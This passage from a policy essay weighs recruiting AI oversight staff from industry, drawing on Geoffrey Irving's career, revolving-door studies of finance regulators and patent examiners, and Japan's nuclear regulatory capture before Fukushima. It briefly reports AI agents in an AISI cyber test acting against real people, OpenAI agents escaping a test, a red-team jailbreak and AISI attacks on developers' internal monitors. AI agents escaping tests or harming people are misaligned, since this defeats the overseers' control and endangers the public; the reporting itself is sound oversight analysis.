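
### Geoffrey Irving's account

Irving's career is an example of the experience a senior recruit from industry can bring. He worked on automated theorem proving at Google Brain, then led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and started work there the following April.

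Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined partly because safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. He also thought governments needed to help companies coordinate, because market pressure kept pushing well-meaning people to put speed before caution. In his view, safety researchers were scarce everywhere, but especially near policy. He admitted some relief at leaving safety work inside a company, which can speed up AI as well as make it safer. He thought this tradeoff was often justified, but it made him uneasy.

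AISI already had people running evaluations, so he worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In his first days there, he also helped get the technical wording right in the Seoul Commitments, the promises AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. Over two years, his advice broadened from safety cases to most of AISI's research. He left in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution. He stayed on as an adviser to AISI.

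In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that when he left DeepMind he had assumed most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside the companies, which have the best models and the most computing power. He called this "a bad take" and blamed it, "uncharitably", on having his "AI lab blinders on". Some research does go most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full access to a frontier model's internals. People who do that work can easily come to see it as the research that matters. Cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink" narrow the field further, so the companies' safety teams pursue a fairly small set of strategies.

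The confession is good evidence of a blind spot, since he was criticising his own judgment. It is weaker evidence of how much opportunity there was outside, because he was about to start an independent research organisation. It concerns which research he valued and doesn't suggest that he went easy on his former employers. He told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down AI development had already passed.

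An oversight body whose staff all have the same training might test the risks that companies already study and miss the others, even if the staff have no sympathy for the companies. Their shared background may also affect how they judge an incident.

Irving may not be typical, since someone who gives up a developer's pay to work in government is probably more worried about AI than the colleagues who stay. He has himself wondered whether an "evaporative cooling effect" shapes how much people at the companies trust models to keep behaving well in new situations. If the doubters leave, former staff will be more critical than the companies they came from.

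### How fast inside knowledge ages

OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in 2024, less than a year after Irving left DeepMind. When 80,000 Hours asked him how companies have trained such models since, he said what he believed but added, "I don't know for certain because I'm not at labs in that period". Although he had been one of the field's senior researchers, he was partly guessing about its most important new technique.

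Knowledge that evaluators build up themselves also goes out of date. AISI and Irregular, an independent evaluator, wrote that a larger computing budget used to make little difference to results because agents got stuck early. Newer agents keep doing better as the budget grows, so tests designed around the old assumption began to underestimate them.

AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). Over a two-year posting, task length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

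The details of how a company trains its current model go out of date fastest, while older lessons can last much longer. Sparrow's racist poems are still a good reason to doubt that a model's good behaviour will carry over to new tasks, and the weakness Barnes found in debates remains unsolved.

Regular rotation makes sense for a few posts that need recent experience of training, but not for the whole technical staff. A recruit on a two-year posting would spend much of it with outdated knowledge of training. Replacing people every year would do more harm than good, since each newcomer has to learn how the oversight body works and may know only one company's methods. Irving pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic take quite different approaches to shaping their models' character. Unlike such a newcomer, an experienced AISI tester has seen models from all the major developers.

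Oversight bodies can also keep up with industry practice without hiring anyone. In July 2026 AISI described attacking the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own systems, which shows its staff how those defences currently work. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Such contact is therefore likely to matter more, but the companies can end it whenever they like.

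### Where else the expertise can come from

Universities are good at measurement. Statisticians and exam researchers developed the kind of method that CAISI used to rank models, and academics from Princeton and Cambridge helped write the guide to reading logs. But academics usually lack the chance to train a frontier model or test one before its release.

Weapons scientists at national laboratories such as Los Alamos in the United States can judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon would work, which a machine-learning engineer from Google usually cannot. The scientists have less experience of getting a chatbot to produce those instructions.

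Intelligence agencies know how attackers behave and how to secure a computer network. AISI needed that expertise after disclosing in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the National Cyber Security Centre then helped it tighten internet controls and monitor tests as they run. Recruits from developers might not have prevented the incident, since OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test weeks earlier.

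Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are probably the closest substitute for company staff, because testing frontier models is their main business. Public bodies can work with them without hiring their people, as CAISI does with the nonprofit OpenMined under a research agreement listed by NIST. But the evaluators too need the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and they lack official standing. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some governments listen only to other governments. AISI often presented METR's or Apollo's findings alongside its own, and officials abroad took them more seriously than if the evaluators had presented them alone.

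### How heavily to recruit from industry

The best argument for hiring heavily from developers is that mistakes in testing tend to favour the company. A tester who fails to draw out a dangerous ability makes the model look safe, and nobody may notice the mistake until someone misuses the model. Officials who cannot challenge a company's explanations end up relying on them, as Japan's nuclear regulator did. Experienced hires can also advise junior staff, who Irving said can benefit from their help. He said AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior staff than senior researchers. He thinks the companies would hardly miss the people who left, because they already have many safety researchers and each additional one matters less, though it would probably be bad if all of them left at once.

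The best counterargument is that most of what testers do doesn't require experience at a developer. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, had never worked at one. The knowledge that only insiders have also goes out of date fastest, and former employees usually can't share much of it because they remain bound by confidentiality agreements. A law requiring companies to disclose how they train their models would give officials more current information than a recruit could, and from every developer rather than just one.

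A few senior people from several developers could teach an oversight body's other staff what to look for and what to ask, and could recognise a bad answer. Filling most technical posts from industry is harder to justify because of pay, conflicts of interest and shared blind spots. There seems to be no published comparison of evaluation teams with and without former company staff, so how much even a few such people improve the results is a matter of judgment.

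## How the prospect of an industry job changes conduct: theory and evidence from finance

A tester who hopes to work for a frontier developer may want to please it, even if she has never worked for one before. Economists have two rival hypotheses about how that hope affects an official's conduct. The quid pro quo hypothesis is that officials go easy on firms that may later hire them, while the schooling hypothesis is that they work harder and more strictly because industry pays for demonstrated regulatory skill. There seem to be no statistical studies of people who evaluate AI models, so the evidence comes from securities lawyers, bank regulators, patent examiners and analysts at private credit-rating agencies.

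### The same incentive in two directions

The quid pro quo hypothesis is the more intuitive one. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, quotes former US congressman Barney Frank on analysts who want jobs at the banks whose deals they rate. Frank thought that criticising a company and then hoping for a job there "goes against what we know about human nature". The exchange does not need an explicit bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, model officials who see which of their predecessors industry hires. If a company hires the lenient ones, the officials still in post learn that leniency can lead to a job.

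The schooling hypothesis owes a lot to two papers from 1995. One of them, Che's *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argued that the revolving door can serve the government, because an official who studies an industry to qualify for a job there may become a better regulator. She may also regulate more aggressively to show firms how good she is. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) explains that officials in the model can build either expertise or influence with their colleagues, and they build whichever firms will pay for.

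Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, treated regulators and the managers of a regulated company as players in a repeated game. If their terms of office end at the same time, the company has little reason to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve the company's performance, provided each side's decisions depend on what happened earlier. Roughly, a company will build a power station only if it expects fair treatment for years afterwards, and a regulator who expects to work in the industry later has more reason to treat it fairly. Salant's result concerns the company's performance, so it is a weaker guide than Che's to how strictly a tester will work.

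A simple formula gives the size of the incentive:

expected gain = change in the chance of being hired × (industry pay − public pay)

Suppose a tester earns £145,000 a year, the top of the pay scale for most AISI technical staff, and a developer would pay her £1 million a year. If something she does at work raises her chance of getting that job by 5 percentage points, her expected gain is 0.05 × (£1,000,000 − £145,000), or £42,750 for each year she would spend in the new job. That is nearly 30% of her public salary.

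Under the formula, a 5-point increase in her chances is worth £42,750 whether she softened a report, as the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts, or found a flaw that everyone else had missed, as the schooling hypothesis predicts. The pay gap determines how large the incentive is, but whether it encourages leniency or skilled work depends on what firms reward.

Firms may reward both leniency and skill. Suppose that softening the report earns the tester 5 points of goodwill but loses her 3 because it makes her look less able. She still gains 2 points, worth £17,100, by being lenient. If softening it earned her 3 points and lost her 5, she would gain the same amount by being strict.

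Public pay would have to rise a lot to remove the incentive. Doubling the tester's salary to £290,000 would only cut the gain from £42,750 to £35,500. The formula leaves out tax and everything other than money. Many AISI staff turned down far higher pay to work there, so they probably respond less to a given sum than the average job-seeker would.

### Strict officials who went on to industry

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, takes companies to court for misleading investors. Its lawyers often leave for the private law firms that defend those companies. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% had joined private law firms, 11% had left for other employers and 58% were still at the SEC.

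The researchers measured strictness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Charging a chief executive takes more work than charging a company and can antagonise people with influence over a lawyer's next job.

As a group, the lawyers who joined law firms were about as strict as their colleagues, although they collected more money in the cases where the SEC collected any. The differences were larger when the researchers compared lawyers by how often their next employer had defended clients against the SEC in the sample. Latham & Watkins, which hired the SEC lawyer William Baker, had done so six times. A lawyer whose next employer was at the 75th percentile on this count, instead of the 50th, had collected 28% more in damages. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely in such a lawyer's cases,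 and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

The firms with the most use for SEC experience had therefore hired the tougher prosecutors, which fits the schooling hypothesis. But talent could produce the same pattern, if the best lawyers win bigger cases and also get the best jobs. deHaan and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for elite law schools, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, and their results held. They also argued that the distinction may not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tough prosecutors either way. It does matter for whether job prospects change conduct, because if talent explains the whole pattern, the prospect of a job did not make lawyers work harder.

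The researchers also found some signs of leniency. Among SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those in the Washington office, who had the best access to senior officials, were less likely to have criminal proceedings attached to their cases. Companies paid lower damages when their defence firms employed many former SEC lawyers. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge a chief executive. But each effect appeared in only one of the three measures. The last-year effect also disappeared when the researchers compared each lawyer's last-year cases with that lawyer's earlier ones, though only 15 of the lawyers who left for law firms had cases in both periods. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, kept the same overall conclusion and the signs of leniency.

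The biggest gap in the study is the cases that never reached court. The SEC does not disclose which companies it investigated and then left alone, so the data would not show a lawyer quietly dropping a case. The researchers tested for this indirectly using cases with heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice but to act, and found no extra leniency. That is reassuring but far from conclusive. *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) examines how the study measured career incentives and regulatory oversight. Both measures are rough. For instance, a firm's number of accounting cases is only a proxy for how much it values SEC experience.

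deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms. In a smaller sample of 195 observations, each pairing one lawyer with one case, these lawyers got much the same results as their colleagues. This is one of the few statistical findings on people who enter government from industry. It offers only limited comfort about a former OpenAI engineer at AISI, because the lawyers came from firms that represent the accused and not from the accused companies themselves.

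Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied a much larger group, using the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for US banking regulators such as the Federal Reserve. They compared moves in and out of these jobs with the number of severe orders, such as cease-and-desist orders, that the regulator issued in the same state and year. If banks reward leniency, they should hire fewer officials when enforcement is harsh.

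The researchers instead found that more officials left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and that the number joining regulators rose about six times as much. The researchers interpreted this as schooling, in which people join a regulator to learn the new rules and then sell what they know. But the study compares states and years rather than individuals, so it does not show which officials banks hired. A bank in trouble with its regulator needs people who understand the regulator, and even during a crackdown it could choose the most lenient of them. The researchers themselves called their test "admittedly naïve".

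They also pointed out a drawback of schooling. If industry pays officials for knowing the rules, officials gain when the rules are complicated, and even strict officials may favour complexity that does nothing for the public. At an AI oversight body, this could produce an elaborate testing regime that only former staff know how to navigate.

The CVs also show that banking regulators have trouble keeping staff. About 88% of people who joined one in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. Before the financial crisis, departures to the private sector rose in good economic times. AI companies are booming, so oversight bodies should expect to lose their most qualified people fastest.

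### What firms get from hiring officials

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015. When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry, or 0.8% if the person joined the board or became one of the top three executives. Investors evidently valued these hires, but the price alone cannot show whether they expected the firm to gain expertise or favours.

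Shive and Forster therefore looked at how the firms behaved after the hire. In the following quarter, a firm's idiosyncratic volatility, meaning the swings in its share price that general market movements don't explain, was lower by about 7.5% of its average. The firms also borrowed less relative to their size, and some paid out less in dividends. These changes did not follow when a firm hired someone with no regulatory experience, or someone from an agency that did not regulate it. Shive and Forster concluded that firms often hire former regulators because they need to reduce their risks, perhaps after pressure from the regulator.

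The study found little sign that a firm's fines or other penalties fell in the two years before or after it hired a former official. Because the data covered only public enforcement, the study concluded only that any quid pro quo "is not flagrant". It is better evidence of what former officials do for a new employer than of how they treated that firm while in government.

A newer study of the whole US executive branch suggests that the benefits to firms are less innocent. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio linked 420,153 executives at 12,869 firms to 187 agencies. They found that firms won more government contracts after hiring a regulator who had left office within the past two years. The regulator may have known how agencies choose their suppliers or had friends there. Either way, the result does not show that the regulator had been lenient before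 leaving office, but it does mean that some firms gain from recent government experience in ways unrelated to managing risk.

### Favours to a particular employer

The strongest evidence for quid pro quo comes from studies that link a person's decisions to the firm that later hired them. Analysts at credit-rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They work for private companies, but they have the same conflict of interest as officials because they judge firms that may offer them jobs.

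*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in departing analysts' ratings with changes in other agencies' ratings over the same period. The departing analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers before they switched jobs, but there was no evidence that they inflated their ratings of other firms. Their ratings of the hiring firms also became less informative about credit quality.

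Kempf's study of Moody's found support for both hypotheses. She followed 245 analysts who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009 on securities built from pools of debt. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured the analysts' errors by the size of the corrections made to their ratings. A separate team at Moody's makes these corrections, so the analysts did not control the measure.

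An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at one of the banks. This is close to the 5 points assumed in the worked example above, so that assumption is not unreasonably high.

Kempf then tried to separate effort from talent, which deHaan and colleagues could do only partly. She compared the same analyst at times when the chance of a bank job was higher or lower. That chance varied with sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff, and with the departure to a bank of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different products. When the chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, an analyst's ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate. This is the best evidence in these studies that the prospect of an industry job makes people work harder.

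Kempf found that the job market as a whole rewarded accuracy, but a bank was also more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about one of its own deals. Optimism did not improve an analyst's chances of being hired overall. According to ProMarket, an online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the analysts she studied usually performed about as well as others when rating their future employers' securities, but their performance on those securities deteriorated in their last year at Moody's.

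These results may not carry over to government, where no customers punish bad work. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides a cleaner test with officials, using more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners leave for the law firms that file applications for inventors, so examiners judge applications from firms they might like to join. The cover page of each letter from the office shows both the examiner's name and the firm's. Supervisors must review every decision but usually approve it with little scrutiny.

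The test is cleaner because applications reach the examiners in each specialised unit more or less at random, so an examiner cannot pick out the strong ones from a favoured firm. The researchers could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms, so a generally generous examiner does not distort the result.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. This could mean that examiners join firms whose work they already respect, so the researchers also looked at firms that examiners might have wanted to join but didn't. Examiners could not know which firms would have openings, but they probably knew where they wanted to live. Their grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. This comparison excludes cases where the filing firm itself later hired the examiner, according to the researchers'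 summary for the Cato Institute.

Examiners were most lenient in years when firms were hiring and less lenient in recessions. This suggests that they were responding to job prospects, since admiration for a firm should not depend on the state of the economy. Examiners who later left were also more lenient toward firms near the university where they had studied, while those who stayed were not. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that these applications were held to a lower standard.

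Tabakovic and Wollmann noted that an explicit deal, a tacit understanding and a social norm would all leave the same pattern in the data. They also could not tell whether the hope of a private job made examiners work harder overall, so they did not think their results alone justified limits on later employment. By comparison, they described the ratings inflation that Cornaggia and his co-authors found as modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation.

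The examiners changed their behaviour for fairly small sums. An examiner with two years on the job earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a newly hired patent attorney could make as much as $160,000. Even for the lowest-paid examiner, a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of being hired would be worth only $4,250 a year. The AISI tester's incentive of £42,750, about $57,000, is more than ten times as large. She would not necessarily be ten times as lenient, but the problem at AISI can't be dismissed because the incentive is too small to matter.

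### Why the results differ

In *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Asaf Eckstein, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and two students argue that the revolving door's effects depend on the agency, the official's seniority and the job in industry. They examined 6,430 directors and executive officers of S&P 500 companies and found that 495 had worked in government. Of these, 65 came from the Federal Reserve, only 13 from the SEC, and few or none from the Environmental Protection Agency. Only 128 of the 495 had moved within the sector where they previously worked. The data cover only directors and executives, so they would miss an AISI tester who joined Google DeepMind as an engineer.

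Much of the disagreement between the other studies comes from differences in what an official could gain, and from whom. To do a favour for a future employer, an official needs some idea of who it will be. The patent examiners were most generous to the firm that eventually hired them and less so to its neighbours. Kempf's analysts performed worse in their last year, when some of them may already have been talking to a bank. No SEC lawyer in the sample joined a law firm that he had opposed in court, so few would have had a chance to favour a future employer directly.

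Strictness improves job prospects only if potential employers can see it. Court records name the SEC's lawyers and show what they won. Investors and a second team at Moody's later find out whether a rating was right. Patents are also public, but a weak one attracts little attention, and citations take years to accumulate. A firm that gets an easy patent knows at once that the examiner was generous, but hardly anyone notices a rigorous one.

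The effect of job prospects also depends on whether a decision benefits one firm in particular. A generous rating helps the bank selling the deal, and an easy patent helps the law firm that filed for it. An SEC prosecution hurts a company, but the SEC lawyer's next employer is usually a law firm with many other clients. That firm loses little when the SEC wins such a case, and it later gains a colleague who knows how the SEC does so. Officials gain even more from strict rules for a whole industry, since these raise the pay of everyone who understands them.

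| Officials or analysts | Could they guess the next employer? | Could outsiders judge their work? | Did a decision favour that employer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyers | Seldom | Yes, from court records | Seldom | Stricter, if they joined specialist firms |
| Moody's analysts | Sometimes | Yes, from later corrections | Yes | More accurate overall, but generous to particular banks |
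| Patent examiners | Often, at least roughly | Poorly | Yes | More lenient |

Three groups are too few to test this explanation, and anyone who knows the results can find conditions that fit them. Patterns within the studies support it better. The same Moody's analysts, with the same training and managers, were rigorous in general but generous to particular banks.

### An AI evaluator with a handful of possible employers

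A tester at AISI or CAISI can guess her next employer far more easily than an SEC lawyer can. Suppose a favour to a company raises her chances of being hired there by 5 percentage points if the company turns out to have an opening, and does nothing otherwise. If a hundred companies are equally likely to have the opening, a favour to one of them is worth about £430 a year to her. If there are five, it is worth £8,550. She may test models from all five and could be lenient to each, which would raise the total to £42,750, whereas most of the SEC lawyers in the sample appeared in only one case.

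Much of what AISI and CAISI find never becomes public, so a developer can see how a tester described its model's weaknesses, but its rivals and the public usually cannot. The developer therefore knows when a tester has been generous, while a tough tester gets little credit elsewhere. A test report also usually concerns one company's model, much as a patent decision concerns one application. In these respects, the tester looks more like a patent examiner than an SEC lawyer.

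An AI tester who wants a job at a developer has good reason to find as many flaws as she can, because developers need people who can break their models. This is a large difference from patent examination, where an examiner who rejects an application gives the law firm nothing it wants. When AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, it showed OpenAI the skill that the company's own safety testers need and gave it a chance to fix the fault before criminals found it.

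The incentives of a tester who hopes to work for a developer change once she has found a flaw and must decide how severe to call it. The developer benefits from hearing privately that its safeguards fail, but it loses if the report rates the failure as severe, recommends delaying the model, or reaches other governments before the company is ready. The most likely effect of a possible job at a developer is therefore good testing followed by soft reporting. Severity ratings, wording and publication dates are better evidence of this effect than the number of flaws found, which might show nothing wrong or even make the most compromised testers look like the best ones.

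Teamwork may limit the damage. A patent examiner decides largely alone, while AISI's testers often work in teams, where a colleague with no plans to leave might object to softened wording. However, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference in the effect of career incentives between smaller and larger SEC teams. If most of a team hopes to work for the same few companies, its members may not correct one another.

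Short postings make the problem worse because staff spend more of their time close to a job change. Kempf's study found the problem in the analyst's last year, and Cornaggia and his co-authors found inflated ratings in the period before analysts switched jobs. The last year is half of a tester's two-year posting, but only a sixth of a six-year contract at the EU AI Office. Frequent rotation keeps technical knowledge current, but it also leaves a large share of the staff about to look for work at any given time.

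The AI Office's lawyers have different career incentives from its technical evaluators. A lawyer who helps to fine a company under the AI Act could later join a law firm that defends such companies, and a record of tough cases should help her get that job, as it seems to have helped the SEC's lawyers. But that incentive applies only to cases that become public. The SEC study had no data on investigations that lawyers dropped, and outsiders would find it just as hard to judge a case that the AI Office settled early in exchange for weak commitments. An evaluator who hopes to work for the provider itself would have the most reason to recommend such a settlement.

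It will be hard to find out whether any of this happens. AISI could in principle repeat the patent study on itself, since it knows who tested which model and can often learn where they went afterwards. But the patent study covered over a million decisions, and the SEC study covered 666 pairings of a lawyer with a case. AISI has tested a little over 30 advanced models, and many of its testers have not left yet. Even if testers gave their future employers' models as large an advantage as patent examiners did, AISI probably could not detect it in a sample that small. A finding of no bias would therefore mean very little for several years, and an oversight body that waited for statistical proof before managing the risk could wait a long time.

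## What nuclear regulation shows

Nuclear regulators have long had the difficulty that AI oversight bodies face now, because a few companies own the reactors and, with their suppliers, employ most of the people who understand them. There seem to be no statistical studies of nuclear regulators like those of patent examiners and SEC lawyers. The evidence comes from inquiries into particular failures, which can show in detail how officials reached a decision but not how often staff ties influence decisions.

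### How people moved in Japan

When three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was Japan's main nuclear regulator. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power at home and sold Japanese reactor technology abroad. The United States had separated regulation from promotion almost 40 years earlier, according to The Washington Times (2011).

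Senior Japanese officials often took well-paid jobs near the end of their careers at companies their ministry had dealt with, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex-bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011) reports that METI counted 68 former career officials who had taken top positions at the country's 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years. Five had gone to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, and 13 held senior posts at power companies in 2011.

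That is little more than one official a year, and the count covers the whole ministry, so few of them may have inspected a reactor. But they were senior enough to overrule people who had. The Japan Times' *METI hit for amakudari habits that put retirees in Tepco* (2011) reported that Toru Ishida, who had run METI's energy agency, left in the summer of 2010 and became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011. He resigned after the accident made him a symbol of the practice.

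Japan had tried to restrict such moves. Until 2008, for two years after leaving their ministry, officials needed permission to join a company that had close contact with it, according to *Ending “Amakudari” Descent from Heaven at Last?*. Japan Press Weekly, a Communist Party newspaper, reported that retired METI officials spent those two years at banks or other companies before joining TEPCO's board. In 2008, before Ishida joined TEPCO, a reform instead restricted officials from asking companies to hire their colleagues.

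People also moved from industry into regulation. The Associated Press examined 95 people at the three main nuclear regulatory bodies and found that 26 had ties to the industry or to groups promoting nuclear power, The Washington Times reported. The 95 included members of advisory panels, so the figure does not show how many inspectors came from power companies. A spokesman for an industry research institute defended the appointments, saying that nuclear energy is a specialised field and panels need insiders.

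NISA relied for technical support on the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a separate public body created in October 2003. JNES took on engineers from reactor manufacturers and power companies, who knew the equipment far better than most ministry officials did. Their experience did not guarantee careful checking. In 2009 JNES found an error in a manual that its inspectors had used, without checking it closely, to certify nuclear fuel rods, and then discovered that they had made the same mistake three times before.

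### A blackout that operators did not have to plan for

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. Its members interviewed 1,167 people and could use parliament's powers to obtain documents. Their report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission concluded that regulators and companies had in effect reversed roles. When a new regulation was coming, officials would ask the operators what they intended to do and let them comply voluntarily.

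The clearest example concerns a station blackout, in which a plant loses alternating-current power from both the grid and its own generators. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so without power to pump cooling water, the fuel can melt within hours.

Other countries introduced new rules for blackouts, and Japanese officials discussed adding the loss of AC power to their own safety guideline. NISA, the nuclear regulator, told the operators that they did not need to consider a blackout, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked the operators to write the report explaining why considering one was unnecessary.

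The guideline did not change. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) states that TEPCO's emergency manual had no instructions for a prolonged blackout. Kurokawa had chaired the commission.

From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave the company no specific instructions. NISA kept no record of its assessment of the plant's tsunami defences and did not tell the public about it, so outsiders had no way to object.

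On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level, which put the ground around the reactor buildings under some 4 metres of water. The flood destroyed emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three units lost all power, including their batteries, and a fourth lost its batteries later. Workers tried to follow an incomplete emergency manual by flashlight. According to TEPCO's analysis, the fuel in Unit 1 began to be damaged that evening. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

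The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of NISA's request to the operators, because NISA had failed to respond when the commission asked several times. An inquiry without those powers might never have learned of NISA's request.

NISA was just as passive about earthquakes. After Japan revised its seismic guideline in 2006, NISA told operators to check their existing plants against it. In 2009 it accepted an interim report on one Fukushima reactor that covered only the reactor building and seven pieces of equipment. The final reports were due that June, but TEPCO decided on its own to postpone them to January 2016. NISA did not enforce the deadline, and TEPCO had not reinforced Units 1 to 3 by the time of the accident.

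The seismic delay is good evidence of how NISA treated a company that missed a safety deadline, but weaker evidence of what caused the meltdowns. TEPCO blamed the tsunami, and the commission could say only that the shaking might have damaged Unit 1.

The commission judged events in hindsight, which makes warnings look more obvious than they were. But Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, the advisory body that wrote the guidelines, was just as critical. Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* quotes him telling parliament in 2012 that while global standards improved, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them.

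### Staff movement, the ministry's double role and lack of expertise

The commission gave several explanations for capture, and staff movement was not the main one. It condemned "incestuous relationships" between regulators and business and wanted to stop regulators from returning to the ministries that promoted nuclear power. But in its conclusions, it did not attribute the decisions about blackouts or tsunamis to any official's hope of a job at TEPCO.

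NAIIC put more weight on METI's double role. NISA's officials worked for METI, whose policy was to expand nuclear power, and NAIIC found that this made them still more reluctant to write new rules. Kurokawa and Ninomiya went further and argued that both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission had lacked independence from the start. The Nuclear Safety Commission had also begun inside an agency set up to promote the industry.

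The commission found that regulators' lack of expertise "resulted in 'regulatory capture'". Officials who could not assess the companies' technical arguments tended to accept them. For example, NISA adopted a civil engineering society's method for estimating tsunami heights without checking whether it was valid, although the power companies had been improperly involved in choosing it. The Washington Times reported that regulators did not see it as their job to scrutinize TEPCO's data and computer models.

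Regulators and companies also shared an interest that had little to do with careers or expertise. Both had assured the public that nuclear power was safe, and a strict new rule would have suggested that existing plants were unsafe. It might also have helped opponents who were suing to close those plants. Even an official who had never worked in industry and never wanted to could therefore have preferred to leave the rules alone.

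The ministry's double role probably did more harm than *amakudari*. The double role affected every NISA official throughout their time there, while the utilities gave top posts to about 14 former officials a decade from across the ministry. The lack of expertise is harder to rank, because JNES had engineers with industry experience. They could have calculated what a blackout would do to a reactor, but NISA decided whether operators had to prepare for one.

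Nobuo Ikeda, president of the Agora Institute, a Japanese think tank, criticised the commission's explanation soon after it reported. In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, Ikeda (2012) pointed out that Kurokawa's English preface blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and "groupism", while the Japanese version blamed employers' practice of hiring graduates in yearly groups, promoting them by age and keeping them for life. In that version, part of the trouble was that people moved too little, because officials who expected to spend their whole careers in one ministry had good reason to protect it.

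Ikeda accepted that the regulator had been captured but denied that the problem was especially Japanese. If it were, he argued, plants elsewhere would be safe. He also objected when the commission treated the utilities' campaign for looser radiation limits as evidence of capture. In his view, most radiation biologists thought the international recommendations were too strict, so officials who agreed with the utilities might have been following the science. His claim about scientific opinion is contestable, and he thought the evacuation did more harm than the radiation. But he was right that agreeing with a company is not enough to show capture. The blackout case is stronger evidence of capture because NISA asked the companies to write the agency's justification.

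### The 2012 reform

In June 2012, parliament passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission that September. The authority is attached to the Ministry of the Environment, which does not promote nuclear power. New safety requirements followed in July 2013, and for the first time operators had to bring existing reactors up to new standards. The same law called for JNES to be dissolved and its work merged into the authority, which members of parliament discussed in the House of Representatives Environment Committee (*衆議院環境委員会速記録（議事速報）*, 2013). The merger put the technical staff and the people making decisions in one organisation.

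The law also included what became known as the no-return rule, which barred all staff of the authority's secretariat, junior and senior, from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear energy. For the first five years it allowed exceptions for unavoidable transfers, taking account of the person's motivation and suitability. The commission reported on 5 July, about two weeks after the law passed, and asked for the rule to apply "without exception".

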